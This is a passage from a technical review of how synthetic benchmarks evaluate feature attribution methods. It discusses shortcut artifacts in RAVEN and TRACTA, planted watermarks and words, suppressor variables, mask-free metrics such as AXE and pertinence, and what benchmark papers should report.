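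This artifact alone could raise a classifier's accuracy from 25%, the rate for guessing among all four classes, to at most 50%, the rate for recognising class 0 perfectly and guessing among the other three. Classes 1 and 2 are harder to tell apart using simple statistics. Time reversal turns increasing trends into decreasing ones, so if the background is symmetric in time, the mean, variance and frequencies can't distinguish the two classes.

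The class definitions therefore don't guarantee that the tasks are free of shortcuts. The code repository for *TimeX* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) links to the datasets, so anyone can run the statistic-only baselines on them. To make order matter, a designer could use only two classes, (I, D) and (D, I), and choose start and end values for the ramps that keep the mean equal across both.

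### How the wrong answers gave away the right one in RAVEN

The designer of a classification benchmark has to construct every class with the same care, and in a multiple-choice benchmark that includes the wrong answers. RAVEN, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the best-known benchmark whose wrong answers lacked that care. It tests abstract reasoning with puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. Rules govern how attributes such as shape, size and colour change along each row, and the solver chooses the missing panel from eight candidates, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

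The generator made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the correct answer. Suppose the correct panel contains a medium-sized grey pentagon. Two wrong answers change the shape, two change the size and three change the colour. Six of the eight candidates are then pentagons, six are medium-sized and five are grey. A solver can therefore find the correct answer from the candidates alone by choosing the most common value of each attribute.

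Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained networks on only the eight candidate answers to each RAVEN puzzle. One of these networks chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. High accuracy on RAVEN was therefore no evidence that a network had worked out the rules, although a network that saw the whole puzzle might still have used them.

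Their repaired dataset, I-RAVEN (for "impartial"), generates the candidates with a branching procedure:

1. Start with the correct answer and choose an attribute, such as shape. Keep one copy unchanged and give a second copy another shape.
2. Choose another attribute, such as size. Split each of the two panels into an unchanged copy and a copy with another size.
3. Do the same with a third attribute, such as colour, which produces eight panels.

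In the example, the candidates are now all eight combinations of two shapes, two sizes and two colours. Each value appears four times, so a network cannot find the answer by picking the most common values, and the procedure could have produced the same set starting from any of the eight panels. The accuracy of networks that saw only the candidates fell to about chance.

The repair works for the same reason as time reversal. Swapping the two shapes, for example, leaves the set of candidates unchanged but turns the correct answer into a different candidate, so no property of the set as a whole can identify the correct answer. A cue such as size could remain, because the missing panel is always the last in its row. If the rules often make objects grow along a row, correct answers will tend to be large, and a network could choose the larger of the two sizes. The near-chance results suggest that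 any such cue is weak.

### Removing one channel

Designers who remove a known shortcut often leave others that the same generator creates. *TRACTA* (Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo, 2026) gives an unusually open account of this. Its synthetic benchmark contains 200 simulated sequences of 96 events, such as cyberattacks, transport delays and missile strikes. One task is to decide whether the events in a sequence together cause a lasting breakdown of several connected functions, such as port operations and fuel distribution. Half of the sequences are positive.

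Each event names a target and a location. If these names mean the same thing in every sequence, a classifier can learn which names tend to occur in positive sequences. The benchmark therefore replaces them with labels that are valid only within one sequence. A port might be target 1 in one sequence and target 4 in the next, but a classifier can still tell when events within a sequence involve the same port.

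Romei de Socio and colleagues then tested a very simple classifier with different inputs. It assigns each sequence to the class with the nearest average. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. Random guessing gives about 0.5.

| Input to the simple classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Events with the original names | 0.899 |
| Events with labels local to each sequence | 0.562 |
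| How often targets recur | 0.566 |
| How often locations recur | 0.700 |
| How often targets and locations recur | 0.732 |

The relabelling brought the first baseline close to chance, but other simple statistics still revealed the class to some extent. Summaries of how often the same places recur, which the relabelling was designed to preserve, scored 0.732. The three neural networks that read the relabelled events directly scored between 0.693 and 0.755.

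That similarity doesn't prove that the networks counted repetitions. The test set has only 30 sequences, so differences of this size are within its margin of error. Recurrence may also be partly legitimate evidence, because the definition of a positive sequence includes conditions on the number of distinct targets and groups of locations. Romei de Socio and colleagues conclude that relabelling removes one shallow predictor by construction but doesn't show that the benchmark has no others.

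The benchmark's generator pairs each positive sequence with a negative one that has the same timetable of events, so the timetable does not reveal the class. But 19 of the 100 pairs are split between the training and test sets. A network that memorised a training sequence's timetable along with its label would misclassify the partner, so this overlap could lower scores as well as raise them. Keeping both sequences of a pair in the same set avoids the overlap.

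### Planting a signal that the classifier has to use

The opposite strategy is to plant a simple cue so informative that a classifier must use it to be accurate. Adding a watermark to every image of one class does not guarantee this, because a network can still predict the class from the original content and may ignore the watermark.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found this problem in an earlier benchmark that placed dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. Its designers had assumed that a network would rely on the background alone, but a network trained on the data was highly accurate when given only the background, only the animal, or both.

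Their solution is to weaken the original content by reassigning the labels. For two classes, the procedure keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, and p* is 50%. The designer then modifies the inputs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark whenever the new label is positive. A classifier whose expected accuracy exceeds p* must be using the modification.

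On a finite test set, luck can raise a classifier's accuracy slightly. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, a classifier that ignored the watermark would reach 60% accuracy about three times in 1,000, and 95% practically never.

Zhou and colleagues also define the mask differently. It covers every place where any class could have been modified, even if the given image lacks that modification. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise negative images by the empty space at the top. Using that space would count as an error if the mask covered only the bottom watermark, but their mask includes both places. This solves much of the problem that arises when a network predicts one class by default.

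The researchers trained 100 networks on photographs of similar bird species, using five modifications: blurring, brightness changes, hue shifts, pixel noise and a watermark. With r = 0.5, 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should lie inside the mask, but none of the five attribution methods tested achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features. When masks covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution inside them, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread.

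When r is above 0.5, the original content remains partly informative, so no single division of credit between it and the modified area is correct. Zhou and colleagues calculated a range of acceptable shares using Shapley values, the rule for dividing credit that SHAP approximates. For a nearly perfect classifier, the modified area should receive at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% when r = 0.8. Many of the attribution maps fell outside the range.

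They used the same method on randomly labeled beer reviews, changing every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Networks with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, were more than 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

Decoys made the results harder to interpret. The articles in one half of each review revealed the label, while those in the other half were decoys, all changed to an article chosen at random. When the second half was informative, the networks gave 12.0% of their attention to the informative articles and 12.6% to the decoys. Both numbers varied by about nine points between runs. One network trained on informative first halves focused almost entirely on the right articles, but the other runs did not, so that run alone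 would have been misleading.

Label reassignment ensures that the class information comes from the modified area, but the network may still use pixels outside that area, which affects the scores. For example, if a modification covered 40% of an image and noticeably changed its overall brightness, a network could classify by average brightness over the whole image. Its gradient map would then be flat, with only 40% of its weight inside the mask. Photographs vary so much in brightness that this rule is unlikely to reach 95% accuracy for a small watermark, but it could easily do so in a synthetic series with a uniform background.

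### Planted words

The second major use of this strategy is by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) at Google. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, they planted artificial words in three collections of English text: short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In their most demanding design, both classes contain the same two artificial words, and only the order of those words determines the label. They inserted the words in randomly chosen texts, at random positions at most 50 words apart and in random order, so the original text could not help predict the new label.

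They added these examples to the unmodified data, which made the datasets 20% larger. As decoys, they inserted just one of the two words into some of the original texts and kept the old labels, so a network couldn't determine the label from the presence of an artificial word alone.

Two tests confirmed that the trained networks used the planted words. On texts that all contained these words, the networks were at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, which confirms that nothing else in the texts predicted the new labels. Accuracy on the original test data fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the trained networks could still do their ordinary task.

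Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of an attribution's two highest-ranked words that were planted. The table shows precision for the order-based design, with one good configuration of each method. BERT is a transformer, and an LSTM reads the text word by word.

| Method | BERT, short reviews | BERT, long reviews | LSTM, short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
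| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction. The figures in the first column come from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary on Google's research blog. It recommends using the size of the gradient to check whether BERT classifiers rely on simple word patterns.

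The ranking of attribution methods reverses between BERT and the LSTM. Gradient size ranks first for BERT and last for the LSTM, and the opposite is true of gradient times input. Small choices also affect precision. For BERT on short reviews, changing the baseline of integrated gradients from a mask symbol to a padding symbol lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.14. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of measuring its size lowered precision from 1.00 to 0.42.

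Precision near 0.5 is ambiguous for the same reason as the central jump. Bastings and colleagues observe that the first planted word reveals the label. An LSTM might depend much more on one of the two words, and a method that ranked only that word highly would be faithful but score only 0.5. The other methods found both words more often in the same LSTM, so the second word probably contributed something, but the test doesn't measure how much importance it should have received.

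A method could also get a perfect score by ranking the artificial words first simply because they are new to the network's vocabulary and therefore unusual. The scores don't rule this out because they come only from texts in which both words matter. Running the method on the decoy texts, where a single artificial word has no effect on the label, would show whether it still marks the word.

All the results come from one training run per network. Filippova and Ebert advise repeating the procedure for shortcuts based on something other than particular words, such as grammar. Because the procedure makes one planted signal decisive, it can show that a method misses something the network certainly uses, but not how the method behaves when a network combines many weak cues or relies partly on a feature and partly on an artifact.

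## What a score against a planted mask can show

Even if a designer removes every artifact and knows exactly how a classifier works, readers may still disagree about whether the mask is right, because people use two standards for a correct attribution. One is that it marks the inputs that carry information about the class, and the other is that it marks the inputs that this particular model used. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes this choice for Shapley values and argues that the right standard depends on the application. For example, an auditor who suspects that a credit model uses gender needs to know which inputs the model used.

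An artifact carries information about the class, so if the network uses it, a mask that omits it is wrong by both standards. The standards give different results when a network ignores an informative feature and, less obviously, when a perfect classifier uses an input that carries no information about the class.

### An input that helps without predicting anything

A suppressor variable, like the second pixel in the decoy example, helps a classifier although it doesn't predict the class by itself. A simpler version shows where its weight comes from. Let the class y be −1 or 1, and let ρ be noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier receives two inputs:

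x₁ = y + ρ and x₂ = ρ

When the first input is x₁ = y + ρ, where y is the class and ρ is noise, and the second is x₂ = ρ, a linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁y + (w₁ + w₂)ρ. The noise cancels when w₂ = −w₁, so the best weights are 1 and −1, which give a score equal to y. The first input alone gives the right class only 84% of the time. If the second input recorded the noise at half strength, its best weight would be −2, twice the size of the weight on the input that carries the class.

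When each input also has its own noise with variance s², the cancellation is imperfect. With weights 1 and −c, the remaining noise has variance (1 − c)² + s² + c²s², which is smallest at c = 1/(1 + s²). For s = 0.5, this gives c = 0.8, the weight in the earlier two-pixel example.

These data are sound. The distribution of x₂ is the same in both classes, so a baseline that receives only x₂ stays at chance, and a designer would naturally leave x₂ out of the mask. But in an example with y = 1 and ρ = −1.5, x₁ is −0.5 and x₂ is −1.5. Gradient times input gives x₁ a contribution of −0.5 and x₂ a contribution of 1.5. All the positive evidence comes from x₂, which is outside the mask, and setting x₂ to zero would flip the prediction.

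*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives a medical example. A disease might be equally common in men and women, but the blood marker that reveals it might have a different normal level in each sex. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

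Shapley values show that "carries information" is itself ambiguous. Computing them requires a rule for filling in inputs treated as missing. The interventional rule draws a missing input without regard to the others, which gives −0.5 and 1.5 again. The observational rule draws values that are typical given the known inputs. The expected score then stays at 0 when only x₂ is known, but is −0.46 when only x₁ is known and 1 when both are. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed gives x₁ a value of 0.27 and x₂ a value of 0.73. So even a method that accounts for how the inputs are related can give the suppressor the larger value, because x₂ is informative once x₁ is known.

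### The case for marking only class-related inputs

Wilming, Budding and colleagues hold that an attribution should mark an input only if that input by itself has a statistical relationship with the class, because readers assume this anyway. They offer this as a minimum requirement, not a full definition of importance. They accept that a map of influence can help with debugging, but argue that nobody can interpret one without considering the distribution of the training data.

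They tested attribution methods on 100 datasets of 1,000 small images each, with a class pattern and an overlapping decoy. Their linear classifiers were nearly perfect at the strongest signal, but LIME reached a median AUROC of only about 0.6 against the class pattern, as did permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures the loss of accuracy. Methods based on the covariance between each input and the model's output came close to 1. The two-input example shows why. Its output equals y, so the output's covariance is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same contrast mathematically for a two-input problem.

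These scores don't show that LIME misdescribed the classifiers, because giving weight to the decoy pixels can improve classification. A high score also doesn't show that a method describes individual predictions, since a procedure that always returned the class pattern would pass Wilming and colleagues' test. They observed that for two of the best methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the map for a single image closely matched the average map and barely resembled the image.

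The requirement proposed by Wilming and colleagues also fails when the class depends on a combination of inputs. In the XOR design with two tetrominoes, each pixel has the same distribution in both classes, so no pixel would count as important, even though an accurate classifier has to use both shapes. Wilming and colleagues recognise that such cases need another definition of importance.

Their choice of metric deserves wider use. Because a model may need only some of the class-related pixels, they prefer a metric that doesn't penalize an attribution for omitting others. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of the unrelated pixels fall below it, then compute precision among the remaining pixels. A faithful attribution for a network that uses only the edge of a level shift would score well on this metric.

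### The case against masks

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a metric shouldn't prefer the same explanation for every data point or for every model, and that it shouldn't change when a model's behaviour changes only on inputs unlike the real data. A fixed mask favours the same explanation whatever the network has learned, so scoring against it fails the requirement about models.

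They are equally critical of metrics that alter the inputs. Such a metric generates artificial points around an example and scores an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output at those points. LIME computes roughly the explanation that would score best, so the metric favours methods that share its assumptions.

Their alternative, AXE, works as follows:

1. Take the n inputs that the attribution ranks highest for a data point.
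2. Find the k nearest points in the dataset, comparing only those n inputs.
3. Predict the model's output for the data point from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report how often this prediction is right across the dataset.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on credit and criminal justice models that discriminate by a protected attribute but are built so that LIME or SHAP highlights a harmless one instead. In all ten cases, AXE scored explanations that highlighted the protected attribute above those that highlighted the harmless one. A metric based on altering the highest-ranked inputs failed in three cases, and one based on altering the lowest-ranked inputs failed in seven.

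However, AXE's only information about the model is its outputs on the dataset. Suppose that every triangle comes with a noisy background and every square with a quiet one, and that a table records the shape and noise level of each series. A classifier that uses the shape and one that uses the noise produce identical outputs on these data. AXE therefore gives any explanation the same score for both classifiers and can't detect the shortcut. The ten test cases avoided this problem. Explanations that named the protected attribute scored at least 0.955, while those that named a harmless one scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so the harmless attributes were poor substitutes for the protected one.

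The suppressor example shows a related weakness. If x₂ records the noise at half strength, the model gives x₂ more weight than x₁. But with n = 1, an attribution that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.5 on AXE, while one that ranks x₁ first can reach about 0.84. AXE measures which inputs predict the model's output, so it is closer to Wilming and colleagues' standard than to a measure of which inputs the model used.

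It also needs each input to mean the same thing in every example, as in the tabular data that Rawal and colleagues limit their paper to. In a benchmark with randomly placed windows, step 40 may hold the planted feature in one series and only noise in the next, so even a perfect attribution could look useless.

The objection to masks is right about benchmarks that score attributions without checking whether the network uses the planted feature. It is much weaker when the designer has shown that the network uses that feature, or has set the weights by hand, because the mask then describes the model at least approximately. The requirement to ignore unrealistic inputs is harder to accept. It would rule out the conflict test, and the only ways to distinguish two classifiers that agree on all the available data are to examine their internals or test them on new inputs.

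### What control over the data adds

Baer cites the criticism by Rawal and colleagues and replies that researchers fully control how synthetic data are generated. But this control does little for a benchmark if its designer never runs baselines or conflict tests.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the control to measure what each trained model does. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures built from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The importance of a part is

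f(x) − f(x without the part)

where f is the model's output. The generator can draw a bird without wings and show the background behind them, and the training data include birds with missing parts, so these pictures aren't unfamiliar to the model. For time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace the bird's outline and record its distance from a central point. Their classifier for these series had an F1 score of only 0.63. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the recorded importance comes from the model and not from the class definition. None of the five attribution methods matched it closely. The best, RISE, had a similarity of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

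Measuring importance by removing parts answers the complaint that masks are defined without reference to the model, but the result still depends on the chosen intervention. If a bird's beak and feet each suffice to identify it, removing either one alone may not change the model's output, and both would then get an importance of zero. An artifact in the background would get no importance, because the background isn't one of the parts.

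The tabular version shows how much the score depends on the intervention. It lowers one input by a hundredth of its range and records the change in output, so it roughly measures the gradient. The gradient method scored 0.98, while integrated gradients scored 0.64. The gap doesn't show that integrated gradients are less faithful, because they measure the effect of moving all the way from a baseline to the input. The warning about metrics that share a method's assumptions therefore applies to synthetic data too.

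Success on controlled data with a known answer also doesn't necessarily carry over to the real dataset of interest, as Chaszczewicz points out.

### Evaluation without masks

Recent work on graphs tries to avoid planted answers. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) compares eight attribution methods on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. It measures running time, whether repeated runs agree, and how many changes, made in the order the attribution gives, are needed to alter the prediction. It also defines pertinence, which tests whether that order is better than a random one.

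Pertinence for edges is the fraction of deletions after which the model's output is lower when edges are deleted in order of attribution than when they are deleted in random order, counted over repeated random orders. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for the attribution order and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for a random order, pertinence is 2/3, because the tie counts as a failure. For node features, values are replaced with those from a typical example of another class instead of being deleted.

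Gradient times input did well throughout. On node classification, its pertinence was 0.94 for features and 0.86 for edges, compared with 0.90 and 0.54 for GNNExplainer. Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their software is proprietary, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

Nerini and colleagues state that their metrics measure consistency with the model, not correctness about the world. Even measuring consistency with pertinence requires assuming that a network treats a graph with missing edges much as it treats an intact one. The rule for ties is another problem. If a network's output depends only on the number of edges, as it could in the benchmarks where average degree reveals the class, every order of deletion gives the same outputs. Every comparison is then a tie, and every attribution has a pertinence of zero, including the flat one that describes the network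 correctly. They acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 without the attribution being worse than random, but they still advise rejecting explanations with such scores.

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) plants edges in a graph and checks that the network uses them. The test takes nodes that a network misclassifies, connects each to training nodes that share its correct label, and retrains the network. It then measures how well attributions recover the added edges, counting only the nodes that the retrained network classifies correctly.

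If a network's prediction changes after retraining with added edges, that is evidence that the network used those edges. An ordinary motif benchmark lacks this evidence. But retraining can change some predictions by chance, so a careful experimenter would also retrain without the added edges. The network may not need all the added edges, so a faithful attribution could still have low recall against the planted mask.

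### What each level of evidence supports

The claims that a benchmark's author can make depend on how much they know about the classifier.

| Evidence | Justified claim | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy only | The network uses some difference between the classes. The score measures agreement with the designer's intention. | Whether the network uses the planted feature |
| Baselines at chance as well | The tested statistics don't explain the network's accuracy. | Whether other statistics do |
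| Conflict tests passed as well | These networks follow the planted feature when it conflicts with the tested artifact. | Whether they need all of the mask, or use an artifact that always accompanies the feature |
| Known weights | The method does or doesn't recover this particular computation. | Whether the result holds for trained networks |

The networks' accuracy alone doesn't justify calling a low-scoring method unfaithful or ranking methods by faithfulness. Clean baselines make it more plausible that the score reflects the method, but a ranking is much safer once the networks have passed conflict tests. Even then, the score supports only the claim that a method "finds the planted feature in networks that rely on it". Showing that the method would reveal a shortcut requires a second group of networks that are known to use one.

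Even if 20 independently trained networks all pass the tests, up to 14% of networks trained the same way could still fail, at 95% confidence. It is therefore best to compute attributions on the same networks that passed.

When the weights are known, we know what the model computes, but an author still has to choose whether to measure sensitivity or contribution. In the suppressor example, a mask that contains only x₁ does not match either measure.

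### What a paper should report

Readers can judge which claims a benchmark supports if its paper includes the following:

- **The standard of correctness.** The paper should say whether the mask marks class information or what the model used, and how it treats suppressors and features that are only partly needed.
- **The complete generator.** This includes code, random seeds, background and feature settings, and every step after planting, especially standardisation.
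- **The baselines.** Each needs its input, accuracy and number of test examples, along with evidence that it can detect an artifact added on purpose. One baseline should receive only the parts outside the mask.
- **The behaviour of each network.** Besides ordinary accuracy, readers need the results for every conflicting combination, the number of random starts, and the rule for excluding networks.
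- **The settings of each attribution method.** These include the baseline input and the treatment of negative values.
- **Scores that need no model.** These are the scores of random attributions, the raw input and, for images, an edge filter.
- **Scores by class and by network.** An average can hide a class that the network predicts by default, or a few networks that learned a different rule.
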